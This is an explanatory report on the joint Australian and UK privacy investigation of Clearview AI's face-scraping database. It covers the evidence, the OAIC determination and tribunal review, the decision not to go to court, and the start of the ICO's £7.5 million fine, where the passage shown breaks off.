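# The Australian and UK joint investigation into Clearview AI

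## How Clearview AI works and how the joint investigation was set up

Clearview AI is an American company, founded in New York in 2017, that copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back other pictures of what appears to be the same person, with links to the web pages they came from. The company avoided publicity until January 2020, when *The New York Times* reported on it. Privacy regulators in several countries then began to ask whether it had broken their laws. In July 2020 two of them announced a joint investigation of the company: the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) and its British counterpart, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

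The Australian and UK regulators gathered evidence together but made separate decisions. In 2021, Australia ordered Clearview AI to stop collecting Australians' faces and to delete those it held. In 2022, the UK fined the company £7.5 million and made a similar order. Clearview and the UK regulator were still in court over that decision in October 2026.

### From a photograph to a search result

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), which reports a separate investigation by four Canadian regulators, gives the fullest technical account of the system, based on what Clearview told them. Clearview's crawler, a program that automatically visits public web pages, detects faces in pictures such as a holiday photograph on a public profile. It then scrapes, or copies, each picture along with its title, its description and the address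 of the page. Clearview keeps the picture and these details on its servers indefinitely, so its copy can outlast the original post.

Software then converts the face in every picture in the collection into a biometric template, a set of 512 numbers (called facial vectors in UK documents) computed from its features. Clearview stores the template in a separate database and links it to the picture.

Months or years later, a police officer uploads a photograph of a suspect, which the ICO calls a probe image. The software computes a template from the probe image and compares it with all the stored templates. If the holiday photograph is a close enough match, the officer sees it as a thumbnail in a list of results, with its description and a link to the page where the crawler found it.

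Clearview told the Canadian regulators that it holds no names, addresses or dates of birth for the people in its pictures. The ICO accepted in its *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022), which imposed the British fine, that Clearview gives its customers no opinion on who anyone is. Clearview doesn't need to hold those details because customers follow its links to web pages that may reveal the person's identity, location, movements and behaviour. Clearview also argued to the Canadians that searching for someone's face does no more harm than searching for their name on Google, but a Clearview customer can search for a stranger without knowing their name.

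Clearview said that its crawler copies only publicly viewable pages, skips images behind privacy settings and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell crawlers which pages not to visit. None of these limits is geographic. The ICO found that Clearview took no steps to keep UK residents out of the database, so their photographs could be added like anyone else's. Regulators abroad therefore still had something to investigate after the company stopped offering searches in their countries.

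When the joint investigation began, the database reportedly held more than three billion images. Clearview's website later gave a figure of over 10 billion, and press coverage in April 2022 put it at about 20 billion. By August 2024 the total was around 50 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Aussie privacy watchdog casts evil eye at Clearview, Auror for biometrics collection*. The most recent figure is more than 70 billion. These totals come largely from the company's own statements and count images, not people.

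### What each regulator could do to a company

The OAIC enforces the Privacy Act 1988, which applies to most Australian government agencies and to organisations that either have an annual turnover above A$3 million or trade in personal information. The commissioner at the time, Angelene Falk, could open an investigation on her own initiative, demand documents and examine witnesses. She could then make a determination, which is a formal decision that a company had breached the Act. The determination would declare what the company must do and, where appropriate, award compensation.

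The Australian commissioner could not fine anyone. She had to apply to the Federal Court for a penalty or to enforce a determination that a company ignored. The court could impose a penalty only for a "serious or repeated" interference with privacy, as the reporter Sadler explained in *Privacy watchdog finds Clearview AI breached the privacy of Australians* when the Australian decision came out.

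The ICO enforces the UK's data protection law, which at the time meant the Data Protection Act 2018 and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A British version, the UK GDPR, replaced the EU regulation at the end of 2020. The ICO could demand information from a company, order it to take or stop actions through an enforcement notice, and fine it directly through a monetary penalty notice. Under the UK GDPR, the maximum fine for the most serious breaches was £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. A company that objected had to appeal.

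Australia's maximum penalty was A$2.1 million, or about US$1.5 million, according to MLex's *Joint UK-Australian probe into Clearview AI can spur on global privacy enforcement* (2020), an analysis the regulatory news service published in the month the investigation was announced. The fixed British maximum was then about US$21.5 million, some fourteen times as much.

### From the first enquiries to the announced end

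Published accounts differ on when the investigation started, partly because they use "investigation" for different things. In early 2020 the trade publication InnovationAus reported that the OAIC had "opened an investigation". The spokesperson it quoted in *OAIC investigates 'dangerous' face recognition app* said only that the office had begun making inquiries and would decide what to do once it had the answers. These preliminary enquiries began in January, and according to Sadler, the formal Australian investigation followed in March.

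An Australian investigation was already about four months old when the British regulator joined it. But the joint statement that the OAIC (2020) published on 9 July described the investigation as newly opened and mentioned only "preliminary enquiries" before it. The law firm Lander & Rogers, in *Insights from OAIC investigations into Uber, 7-Eleven, Clearview AI*, dates the start of the joint stage to 7 July.

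The two offices said they would focus on Clearview's use of scraped data and biometrics and would not comment further during the investigation. By then Clearview was saying that its tool was unavailable in both countries, though police in both had tried it. The regulators were interested in Clearview's collection of the data as well as in who could search it.

The end of the joint investigation was announced almost sixteen months later, on 3 November 2021. The OAIC published its determination that day, having made it on 14 October, but the ICO was still considering what formal action to take.

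### The two cooperation instruments

A regulator that uses its legal powers to obtain a company's documents cannot freely share them with a regulator abroad, so the OAIC and the ICO relied on two written frameworks to exchange documents.

One was the Global Privacy Assembly's *Global Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation Arrangement* (2017). The Assembly is a worldwide association of privacy regulators, and any eligible regulator can join the Arrangement by giving notice. Its main purpose is the exchange of confidential information about possible or current investigations. A regulator that receives such information undertakes to:

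- keep it confidential, including the bare fact that another regulator is considering an investigation;
- use it only for the purpose for which the sender shared it;
- pass it to nobody else, even another authority in its own country, without the sender's written consent;
- resist or narrow any request from a third party, a court included, for its disclosure.

A regulator that cannot keep one of these promises under its domestic law has to warn the sender before the exchange. Participants may also share personal data under the Arrangement, but only to the extent that enforcement requires. A sender that wants specific safeguards can ask the recipient to accept a standard set, attached to the Arrangement as a schedule, or can negotiate others.

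The other framework was a bilateral agreement, the OAIC's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the ICO. The British side signed it on 14 January 2020 and Falk on 28 January, and the OAIC (2020) announced it on 20 March. The memorandum provides for joint investigations, and the two offices used it for Clearview about six months after signing it. It was not written for that case and does not mention the company. The projects it suggests include children's privacy and artificial intelligence.

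Unlike the Arrangement, the memorandum excludes all personal data, including images of identifiable people and the templates computed from them. To send each other the search results for a particular individual, the offices would have needed the Arrangement's safeguards or a separate agreement. They could share company correspondence, technical descriptions and legal argument under the memorandum as long as these contained nothing about identifiable people.

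It also requires an office that receives information from the other to ask for consent before giving that information to a third party or using it in an enforcement proceeding or a court case. Each office therefore kept some control over how the other could use its material in an investigation meant to end in two sets of formal decisions.

Neither instrument is legally binding, and both allow a regulator to refuse cooperation or attach conditions to it. Under the Arrangement, regulators should use "best efforts" and, where feasible, explain any refusal in writing within four weeks. The heaviest sanction is suspension or exclusion from the scheme.

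The two instruments gave the offices an agreed procedure, but the power to share information and the enforceable limits on sharing it come from national statutes, which the memorandum summarises. Under section 132 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the UK commissioner needs lawful authority to disclose non-public information about an identifiable person or business, for instance because disclosure is necessary for the commissioner's functions or in the public interest. In Australia, section 29 of the Australian Information Commissioner Act 2010 makes unauthorised use or disclosure of such information a criminal offence, with exceptions that include use for the function for which the office acquired it.

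### Shared evidence, separate decisions

The two offices gathered evidence together, then each considered the outcome alone because each operates under its own country's legislation (OAIC, 2021). They also kept their inquiries into their countries' police forces separate.

Elizabeth Denham, then the UK commissioner, presented this as a model for others. She said international work required ways for different approaches to work side by side, rather than "sharing the same laws or approaches", and that this also reduced the burden on regulators and the companies they regulate. Falk emphasised that Clearview's practices had raised new concerns in a number of jurisdictions and that the two offices could contribute to an international position by working together.

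Both were speaking afterwards and praising their own project. When the investigation began, MLex had suggested more practical motives. The two offices had investigated the Facebook–Cambridge Analytica scandal separately, and the Australian case had stalled in court over which Facebook company to sue. The ICO was also looking for partners outside the EU after Brexit.

Regulators with different laws can still reach a joint decision, as they did in the Canadian investigation of Clearview. In February 2020 the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta each opened an investigation under their own statutes, and they chose to run them as one. *An Enforcement Cooperation Handbook* (2021), from the Global Privacy Assembly, describes how they organised it. Three of the offices already had a cooperation agreement, and they signed another with Quebec for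 this case. The federal office took the lead and sought the others' approval at each step. A shared work plan set out the scope, the timetable and each office's role.

On 2 February 2021 the four Canadian privacy regulators issued a single report. They found that Clearview had needed people's consent and had not sought it, and that its purposes would have been inappropriate even with consent. They recommended that the company stop offering its tool in Canada, stop collecting images of people there and delete those it had. Because Quebec law also requires companies to declare biometric databases to the province's regulator, the report added a finding that Clearview had not done so.

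The Global Privacy Assembly recommends a joint report when the laws are materially similar and the regulators broadly agree. It suggests separate reports when a regulator must issue its own findings or the analyses may diverge, with simultaneous publication if the findings are alike. Australia and the UK issued their findings separately and at different times.

The OAIC had written a joint report with a foreign regulator before, working with Canada's federal commissioner after the 2015 data breach at Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs. But that company later made binding commitments to both regulators. Clearview disputed that Australian law applied to it at all, and a contested order or fine has to be defensible under the law of the country that issues it. This is probably a large part of why the Australian and UK commissioners decided separately, though neither gave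 it as a reason.

The Canadian report came out nine months before the Australian determination, but it ended in recommendations, which Clearview rejected, while the determination was an order. The Canadian work was also available to the OAIC and the ICO while their own investigation was still open. In April 2021 Canada's federal commissioner's office presented the findings at a confidential session of the Global Privacy Assembly's enforcement working group, according to the Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2021). The OAIC was a member of that group, and the ICO was one of its three chairs.

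## The evidence the regulators gathered

Much of the evidence came from Clearview itself. The two regulators had the company's written answers, its website, its patent application and information from police about free trials of the tool. They also used press reports and, in the UK, public statistics on internet use. The ICO describes no inspection of the database in its penalty notice, so it had to infer that Clearview held photographs of people in the UK, which was the fact it most needed.

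### The British trials

At least five British law enforcement agencies tried Clearview's service for free, running about 721 searches in total, according to the ICO. Some of the agencies got matches for people they were interested in. The trials stopped before the end of 2020, and the ICO understood that Clearview had since removed access from UK internet addresses.

The ICO treated 721 as an indication of how many people in the UK the police had searched for. The figure is probably an upper limit, because officers searched for some people more than once and some of the people they searched for may have lived outside the UK. It also counts only the people in the probe images, whereas the ICO considered that Clearview processed the data of everyone in the database each time it ran a search.

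On 21 July 2020, twelve days after the regulators announced their joint investigation, Clearview told the ICO that it was unable to say how many images of UK residents it held. This is plausible, since a face doesn't show where someone lives, but Clearview kept the web address of every picture and could at least have counted those from sites ending in .uk. That count would have missed British users of international social media sites, but it would have given the ICO a rough minimum for the number of pictures from British websites.

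### From ten billion images to "a very substantial number" of residents

Without a figure from the company, the ICO argued that the database would inevitably include images of "a very substantial number of UK residents". It gave three reasons:

- The database held at least 10 billion images, according to Clearview's own website.
- Clearview took no steps to keep UK residents out of it.
- People in the UK use the internet heavily. Official estimates put internet access at 96% of households in Great Britain in early 2020. Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimated that social media and messaging sites reached 98% of British adults online, and that adults spent an average of 49 minutes a day on social media.

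The ICO also argued that Clearview would have had no reason to run the police trials if British police had little prospect of finding anyone, and it pointed out that some searches returned matches.

This is a very strong argument that Clearview held pictures of many UK residents. Even if only one image in a thousand showed a UK resident, a database of 10 billion images would contain 10 million of them. Anyone rejecting the conclusion would have to explain how a worldwide crawler with no geographic filter missed almost everyone in a country where nearly everyone is online.

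It's much weaker as an estimate of how many people were in the database. One person can appear in hundreds of the 10 billion images. The British share would also be lower if the crawler favoured American sites. Ofcom's 98% includes messaging services, where a crawler cannot access most pictures. The time people spend on social media also doesn't show how many public photographs they post.

The arguments from the trials also vary in strength. Clearview's offer of trials shows what the company expected, or hoped, police would find. The matches are better evidence because they came from the database itself. But the ICO did not publish how many of the 721 searches produced a match, or whether police confirmed the matches were correct. A confirmed match rate would have given a rough idea of how likely a person of interest to British police was to be in the database.

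Clearview said it had acted on requests from people in the UK to exclude their images from future searches, a practice it later stopped. The ICO used this evidence only as some mitigation of the company's conduct, but it also suggests that Clearview had itself found UK residents in its collection.

The law at issue concerns the monitoring of people's behaviour within the UK, so the ICO also had to establish that the photographs showed such behaviour. It reasoned that many photographs show people doing something, and that photographs of a UK resident are more likely than not to show behaviour in the UK, because that person spends most of their time there. This inference can be wrong about a single photograph, such as one taken on holiday abroad, but it is hard to dispute for millions of them.

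The tribunal that heard Clearview's first appeal accepted the core of this reasoning. According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *UK First-tier Tribunal overturns ICO enforcement action against Clearview AI*, the tribunal found it reasonable to infer from the database's size that it held images of UK residents and images taken in the UK. Clearview won that appeal on other grounds.

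### The Australian trials

Clearview gave trials to Australian police between October 2019 and March 2020, according to the OAIC (2021). iTnews' *Cop-used Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy, investigation finds* names four forces that took part: the Australian Federal Police (AFP) and the state police of Victoria, Queensland and South Australia. Citing the determination, Sadler reported that officers uploaded photographs of suspects, victims (including children) and themselves.

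None of the four forces became a paying customer. Clearview told the OAIC that it had closed every Australian trial account by the end of March 2020 and now refused all requests from the country. iTnews reported that the OAIC found no evidence of new Australian users after that month.

Some of the officers who searched for themselves lived in Australia and found their own pictures in the database, according to Hi-Network's *Clearview AI slammed for breaching Australians' privacy on numerous fronts* (2021), a reposted press report. These matches gave the OAIC direct evidence that Clearview held photographs of Australian residents, and an officer can confirm a match with their own face far more easily than a match with a stranger's. The ICO relied on matches that it did not describe.

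But this evidence covered only a few people. Hi-Network reported that Falk did not know how many Australians were in the database but thought the number was likely to be very large, because anyone with a publicly accessible photograph might be included. The ICO was in much the same position.

Clearview gave her much the same answer. On 19 August 2020 its Australian lawyer, Mark Love, wrote to the OAIC that the company was "unable to determine the location or nationality of individuals depicted" in its images. The Australian news site Crikey reported this in 2024 from documents obtained under freedom of information law. Love also wrote that Clearview collected only images and their web addresses, and no other data that could show whether a picture was of an Australian. This is hard to reconcile with the Canadian regulators' account, in which the crawler also copied titles and descriptions,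 which can easily reveal where someone lives.

### The patent application

Clearview told the ICO that it offered its service only to criminal law enforcement agencies. The OAIC looked in the company's patent application for evidence that the technology could do more, and found uses including dating, retail, dispensing social benefits, and granting or denying access to a building or device. The law firm Gadens quotes another passage, on learning more about "a person the user has just met".

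Patent applicants often list as many uses as they can think of, so the application is weak evidence of what Clearview planned to sell. Falk used it to make the narrower point that the technology could do these things, which it does support.

Clearview's conduct is better evidence that its customer base could change. According to IAPP, the company had commercial clients until May 2020, when it decided to stop serving them. In 2022 it announced that it had offered its service to Ukraine's government for uses that included identifying Russian combatants and the dead on both sides. The ICO cited this as a use beyond criminal law enforcement, and as an example of how the service might expand and increase the risks to people in the database.

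### What Clearview held back

The ICO accepted that Clearview had replied on time to every set of enquiries, but some of the replies left questions unanswered and restated the company's position that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The ICO did not adjust the fine for Clearview's level of cooperation. teiss' *Should publicly available digital personal data be up for grabs* quotes Love as saying, after the Australian decision, that the company had gone to "considerable lengths" to cooperate and that Falk had misunderstood its business.

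Clearview expressly refused to tell the ICO its turnover. The ICO usually begins a fine with an amount that removes any financial gain from the breach, but it had no figures for Clearview's income or turnover and chose to leave that amount out rather than estimate it. The refusal probably did not affect the maximum fine, because the turnover-based limit applies only to companies with a turnover above about £437 million.

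In Australia, Clearview claimed that its turnover was below the Privacy Act's A$3 million threshold. Sadler reported that the OAIC rejected this argument, noting that the company had supplied "no evidence" for it. Clearview also gave Falk no evidence that it was taking steps to stop collecting Australians' images or showing them to its customers elsewhere.

Neither regulator learned much about deletion. The ICO found that Clearview had no policy on how long it kept data, and the company's written objections to the fine did not indicate when, or whether, it removed images.

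### Each country's police

Each regulator examined only its own country's police. On 16 December 2021, six weeks after the announced end of the joint investigation, the OAIC published a determination against the AFP.

The AFP's trial ran from 2 November 2019 to 22 January 2020 (OAIC, 2021). The users belonged to the AFP-led Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation. Ten of its members registered after hearing about the tool from other authorities, according to iTnews' *Australian Federal Police restricts free software trials after Clearview AI*. They uploaded some pictures to test the tool and others to identify persons of interest and victims in active investigations. Some of the pictures were derived from images that had circulated on underground marketplaces.

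Falk found that the AFP should first have carried out a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of how a project will affect people's privacy and how to reduce the harm. A binding code requires Australian government agencies to do this for every project with a high privacy risk. The AFP had sent photographs of victims to a foreign company without assessing its security, accuracy or safeguards. Falk also found a breach of Australian Privacy Principle 1.2, because the AFP had not taken reasonable steps to set up systems that would ensure it followed the code.

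The AFP replied that this was only a "limited trial" and that the officers had weighed the risks in other ways. They had judged the risks manageable and less important than identifying offenders quickly and removing children from harm. Falk did not accept this as a substitute for the assessment. None of the ten officers had done even the preliminary check that shows whether a full assessment is necessary. Falk said that police use of facial recognition might benefit the public if it came with appropriate safeguards.

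Gaps in the AFP's records also limited what anyone could establish about the trial. *Clearview, OAIC and the Federal Police* (2021), a law blog post that quotes the determination at length, shows that the force had no logs of access to the tool, did not know when the officers had registered and had no record of many of the images they uploaded. On 21 January 2020, the day before the trial ended, a press article quoted an AFP spokesperson saying that the force did not use Clearview. In February the AFP refused three freedom of information requests because it had found no information about the company.

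Falk ordered the AFP to hire an independent assessor to review its privacy practices and to make sure relevant staff completed updated training. The assessor had six months to report and the staff had twelve months to finish the training, according to Hi-Network's *OAIC determines AFP interfered with privacy of Australians after using Clearview AI* (2021).

Her determination did not cover the police of Victoria, Queensland or South Australia, although they had used free trials too, as InnovationAus pointed out. This is probably because the Privacy Act generally doesn't apply to state agencies.

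The ICO's decision against Clearview contains much less detail about the British police. The ICO reported the number of agencies and searches but did not name the five agencies, describe the photographs they uploaded or consider whether they had assessed the privacy risks beforehand. It did not need those details to decide whether Clearview had broken the law.

### Which regulator obtained what

It is difficult to tell from the published decisions how much either regulator relied on material from the other. Clearview's reply to the ICO in July 2020 and its lawyer's letter to the OAIC in August 2020 both concerned the company's inability to tell where the people in its pictures came from. At least some of the joint evidence-gathering therefore seems to have consisted of each regulator corresponding with Clearview separately.

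The ICO cites a French decision against Clearview in its penalty notice but does not mention the OAIC or explain where the figure of 721 searches came from. Such a specific total suggests that someone had search logs, which could have been Clearview's or the police forces'.

The ICO wrote in May 2022 that it had no figures for Clearview's turnover, although the company's claim that its turnover was less than A$3 million had been public in Australia for six months. The ICO may have ignored the claim because Clearview had offered nothing to support it, or the two offices may not have discussed it.

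## Australia: the deletion order, the tribunal review and the decision to stop there

In October 2021 Angelene Falk, the Australian commissioner, found that Clearview had broken the Privacy Act in five ways and ordered it to delete the images of faces it had collected from Australia. Clearview asked a tribunal to review the decision, lost on the main points and withdrew before the case ended, so the order still applies. The OAIC has not established whether Clearview obeyed the order, and in August 2024 the OAIC announced that it would take no further action.

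### The five breaches

All five breaches were of the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), the numbered rules in the Privacy Act on handling personal information. The OAIC's *Privacy Folder*, a set of briefing notes from late 2025, lists the breached principles as APPs 1.2, 3.3, 3.5, 5 and 10.2.

Under APP 3.3, an organisation generally needs consent to collect sensitive information, which includes biometric data used to identify people. Clearview had not asked anyone for consent. Falk said that people who use social media or professional networking sites don't expect a company to turn their faces into templates for "completely unrelated identification purposes". On this view, posting a photograph publicly does not amount to consent for Clearview to make a template from it.

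APP 3.5 requires an organisation to collect information by fair means. Falk called the covert collection "unreasonably intrusive and unfair". According to Gadens, she considered the public benefits but did not accept that the effect on privacy was necessary, legitimate and proportionate. Only a fraction of the people in the database would ever be connected with a police investigation. The possible harm was also lasting, because people cannot cancel and replace their faces as they can a stolen driver's licence.

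The other three findings were that Clearview had not taken reasonable steps to:

- tell people that it was collecting their information (APP 5);
- make sure that the information it disclosed was accurate, given the purpose of disclosing it (APP 10.2);
- set up practices and systems that would keep it within the rules (APP 1.2).

Accuracy mattered because police used the results to look for suspects, and a false match could direct them to an innocent person. Falk named misidentification as one of the risks to people in the database.

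### Clearview's two defences

Clearview argued that its data did not count as personal information and that the Act did not apply to an American company. The OAIC announced that Falk had rejected both arguments.

The claim that Clearview does not handle personal information is hard to reconcile with its product. Australia's Privacy Act defines personal information as information about someone who is identified or reasonably identifiable. Clearview holds no names, but its customers use the product to identify strangers.

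Clearview's second defence, that it had no "Australian link", was stronger. The Act applies to a foreign company only if it has such a link, which at the time required it to carry on a business in Australia and also collect or hold personal information there. Clearview had no Australian office, servers or revenue, and its police trials had ended. Falk answered that the collection itself was business activity. It was automated, repetitive, large-scale and done for profit, and she considered it "fundamental to their commercial enterprise".

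### The orders, and why no fine followed

Falk ordered Clearview to collect no more facial images or biometric templates from people in Australia, and to destroy the ones it already had. Taylor (2024) reported in Guardian Australia that the company had 90 days to comply. Counted from the determination date, that period would have ended on 12 January 2022. Clearview applied for a review on 3 November 2021, the day the OAIC published the decision.

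Clearview was not fined because only the Federal Court could impose a fine, and the OAIC never brought a case there. In its briefing notes, the OAIC describes the main purpose of determinations as education and deterrence, which suggests that it saw the published findings as a large part of the sanction.

### Why copying from Australian servers counted as business in Australia

Clearview's application went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could consider the evidence afresh and replace Falk's decision with its own. The tribunal heard the case on 12 and 13 December 2022. Clearview's founder and chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, testified that the company was still collecting images from websites hosted on servers in Australia, fourteen months after Falk had ordered it to stop.

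On 8 May 2023 the tribunal's senior member, Damien O'Donovan, ruled that Clearview had an Australian link. The lawyers Smith, Bloch and colleagues (2023), in *Ever-expanding jurisdiction*, set out the reasoning. A foreign company with no premises in Australia carries on a business there if it repeatedly does things in the country that form part of its business transactions or support them. These acts need not be commercial in themselves, and a machine can perform them. O'Donovan applied this test in three steps:

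1. Clearview sells searches of an image library, so gathering images is an essential part of its business.
2. Each time the crawler copies an image, anywhere in the world, it carries out a transaction that supports the business.
3. The crawler repeatedly copies images from servers in Australia, so some of these transactions take place there.

It did not matter whether Clearview needed the Australian images in particular. O'Donovan accepted that collecting data does not by itself amount to carrying on a business, but Clearview's collection supplied what it sold. He also found that when an Australian server sends an image to a server abroad, the collection takes place in Australia, which satisfied the second part of the old test.

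The OAIC also argued that Clearview was doing business in Australia when it copied Australians' photographs from a global social network's overseas servers, or copied pages from Australian web domains hosted abroad. O'Donovan rejected both of these wider arguments. In each case, one foreign server passes an image to another, and nothing happens in Australia at that moment. An Australian may have uploaded the picture from Sydney, but that was an earlier and separate transaction.

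The Australian link depends heavily on where the servers holding the photographs are. A photograph on a server in Melbourne helps to establish the link even if it shows a French tourist, but a photograph of a Melbourne resident on a server in California does not. The UK test depends on whether the company's processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK.

The ruling also left Clearview a way to avoid the Act. Kalkine Media's *US firm's Australian image trawling breached privacy* reports O'Donovan's remark that to "move beyond the reach" of the Act, the company would have to stop taking images from Australian servers. Large social networks keep copies of the same photograph in several countries, so Clearview could stop using Australian servers and still collect many Australians' faces. The ruling brings many foreign companies under the Act, but it protects Australians much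 less than that suggests.

### Two breaches instead of five

The tribunal found fewer breaches than Falk had. Lander & Rogers' *Case study* lists four principles at issue, APPs 1.2, 3.3, 3.5 and 5.1, and reports that the tribunal found breaches of only 1.2 and 3.3.

O'Donovan agreed with Falk on consent. An image of a face becomes sensitive information when a company acquires and uses it for biometric identification, and there was "no suggestion" that the people in the images had consented to this. Bright Law's *When is a foreign company subject to Australian privacy law?* dates the breach from at least February 2020. The breach of APP 1.2 followed from the lack of consent, since a company with adequate systems would not have collected sensitive information from everyone without asking.

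The tribunal did not find that Clearview had collected the images by unfair means or failed in its duty to notify people. This narrower view is defensible. APP 3.5 concerns how a company obtains information, and Clearview said it copied only pages that anyone could open. Much of Falk's argument was about how Clearview later turned the pictures into templates and sold searches of them. Her strongest point is that the collection was secret, so people could not object to it. The Act requires only reasonable steps to notify people, and these may be minimal when a company has no contact details for the people in its pictures.

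The finding on consent was damaging to Clearview on its own, because a company that copies billions of images of strangers' faces has no practical way to ask each person's permission first.

### How the law changed in 2022

Parliament amended the Australian link test while the review was under way, and the new version took effect on the second day of the hearing. It removed the requirement that a foreign company collect or hold personal information in Australia, so carrying on a business there is now enough. O'Donovan found that Clearview met both versions.

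The change was meant to cover foreign companies that do business in Australia but receive Australians' data indirectly, such as from another company in the same group. But once a company has an Australian link, the amended Act covers all the personal information it handles anywhere, including information about people with no connection to Australia. Smith and colleagues say this is generally acknowledged to be unintended. In early 2023, a review by the Attorney-General's Department proposed limiting the Act to information connected with Australia. Pace, Kneller and colleagues, of the law firm Gadens, suggested the EU's GDPR as a possible model for a narrower test.

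The maximum penalty a court could impose on a company also rose in 2022, from A$2.22 million to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained, or 30% of its adjusted turnover during the breach. The higher maximum would probably not apply to scraping before the change, but it could apply to any later breach of the Act by Clearview.

### The withdrawal

In May 2023 the tribunal decided which rules Clearview had broken and left the orders for a later hearing. On 3 July 2023 Clearview filed a statement from Ton-That with the new claim that the company had stopped all crawling in October 2022 to set up a new database, and that by the time it resumed in January 2023 it could prevent its crawler from collecting anything from Australian servers.

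This contradicted his evidence at the hearing, on which the tribunal had based its findings. If all crawling had stopped in October 2022, the company could not have been collecting images from Australian servers that December. On 10 July the tribunal declined to make final orders and scheduled another hearing for September to settle the facts. It also ordered Clearview to produce documents by 14 August showing, among other things, that the block worked.

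Clearview withdrew its application on 8 August, six days before the documents were due. According to the OAIC, the tribunal had not yet made its final decision, so Falk's determination remained in force with all five breaches and the deletion order. This left Clearview with more breaches than the two the tribunal had found, but it no longer had to prove its claim about the block.

Even a perfect block would not have satisfied Falk's order, which covered images from individuals in Australia. The crawler could still have copied their photographs from servers elsewhere, and the block would not have deleted anything already collected.

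### The decision not to go to court

Early in 2024, press reports suggested that Clearview was still collecting Australians' images. The OAIC considered asking the Federal Court to enforce the determination. Internal papers it released under freedom of information law show what it took into account.

The office's lawyers estimated that a court case would cost A$550,000 if Clearview contested it and A$210,000 if it did not. The office would first need permission to serve the papers abroad, and a contested case might take one to two years to reach judgment. The office had already paid CyberCX, a security firm, A$20,000 for a report.

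A judgment might also have had no effect in the US. In May 2024 a Federal Court judge refused to extend an injunction requiring the social media company X to hide a video of a stabbing from users worldwide. Experts had agreed that an American court would be highly unlikely to enforce the injunction. Carly Kind, who had become Privacy Commissioner, told colleagues that the case was relevant to Clearview. An order about Australians' faces would have interfered much less with people in other countries, but the OAIC would still have had to enforce it against a company with no premises or revenue in Australia.

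By 1 July the office had decided against court action. One official later cited the lawyers' view that there was a "lack of practical benefit" in going further. An early draft of the public statement had Kind saying she had no evidence of a breach of the determination, and that the limits of current technology made it hard to tell whether Clearview was still operating in Australia. The lawyers avoided telling organisations directly not to use Clearview because they feared this could imply that the OAIC was doing nothing about a company it thought was still breaking the law.

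The OAIC's (2024) statement of 21 August did not include the remarks about evidence or technology. Kind said that the OAIC had already investigated Clearview, as had regulators in at least three jurisdictions, and that the company had faced a class action in the US. She was not satisfied, "considering all the relevant factors", that further action was warranted "at this time". She added that the determination still stood.

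### The objection that nobody had shown compliance

Critics pointed out that Clearview had given no sign of obeying the order, and the Australian Greens called for "further investigation", Taylor reported. Senator David Shoebridge had asked Kind about compliance at a hearing in May 2024. She replied that the question was hard to answer because Clearview was not present in Australia and checking was a technical matter. The OAIC later answered in writing that Clearview was required to confirm that it had complied. The August statement does not mention any confirmation.

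Clearview's own remarks strengthen the objection. InnovationAus' *OAIC won’t pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach* cites an interview in which Ton-That claimed, much as the company's lawyer had in 2020, that the company could not tell whether "an Australian citizen or resident" was in any of its images. If so, Clearview could not have identified Australians' photographs to delete them. Deleting everything collected from Australian servers and .au addresses would still have left Australians' pictures from most international sites.

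The reasons Kind gave in public are also weaker than those in the internal papers. Other regulators' investigations could not establish whether Clearview had deleted Australians' facial data. The American class action was about US law, and its settlement offered the plaintiffs a 23% stake in Clearview, valued at about US$51.75 million, because the company could not afford to pay a judgment. OAIC staff had noted in June 2024 that a regulator could not obtain such a settlement and that its terms let Clearview continue to operate. A US judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but an appeals court set it aside in 2026. The cost of a court case and doubts about whether a judgment could be enforced were much better reasons to stop, but giving them publicly would have meant admitting that a foreign company could ignore a determination at little risk.

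The OAIC has also faced criticism for being too restrictive. In November 2025 Colm Gannon, who heads the Australian branch of the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, told a Senate committee that the office's decisions had kept police from using technology that could identify abused children and their abusers. But Clearview had itself stopped serving Australian police by March 2020, and Falk's decision on the federal police required better privacy assessments and did not ban facial recognition.

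### From Clearview to generative AI

Falk had used the 2021 determination to argue for wider changes. She wanted the government's review of the Privacy Act to consider restricting or prohibiting the scraping of personal information from online platforms, and she questioned whether the platforms were doing enough to prevent it. In August 2023, the month Clearview withdrew, the OAIC and 11 other privacy regulators said in a joint statement that social media companies and operators of other public websites must take reasonable steps to protect the personal information on their sites from unlawful scraping.

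In her 2024 statement, Kind called Clearview's practices at the time of the determination "troubling" and said they were becoming more common as companies gathered data to develop generative AI models. An internal note from July 2024 had already listed the determination as action the OAIC had taken against the use of web crawlers to collect personal information for training models.

The comparison is strongest for collection, since both kinds of company may copy personal information from public pages without asking. It is less clear that the finding on consent applies to chatbot developers, because it depended on Clearview's use of faces for biometric identification. A developer that trains a chatbot on public text may collect much information that is personal but not sensitive. The OAIC has since published guidance on how the Privacy Act applies to developing and training generative AI models,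 and separate guidance for organisations that use commercial AI products.

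## The United Kingdom: the £7.5 million fine and the appeals over jurisdiction

In November 2021 the ICO announced that it planned to fine Clearview just over £17 million (Daily Research News Online, *ICO Appeal Overturns Clearview GDPR Decision*, 2025). In May 2022 it fined the company £7,552,800. The appeals since then have been about whether UK data protection law applies to Clearview. No tribunal has yet decided whether the company broke that law or whether the fine was the right size.

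### The notices of May 2022

The ICO issued two notices on 18 May 2022. The enforcement notice ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' publicly available personal data for its database and to delete what it had already collected, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO seeks to appeal data privacy decision on Clearview AI*. In the monetary penalty notice, the ICO found that Clearview had been breaking the GDPR, and then the UK GDPR, since the EU regulation took effect on 25 May 2018. It listed seven kinds of breach:

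- using people's data unfairly, unlawfully and without their knowledge;
- having no policy to ensure that it kept data no longer than necessary;
- having no lawful basis for using personal data;
- using biometric data without meeting any of the extra conditions for it;
- failing to give people the required information about what it was doing;
- impeding people's rights to see, correct or delete their data and to object to its use;
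- never carrying out a data protection impact assessment.

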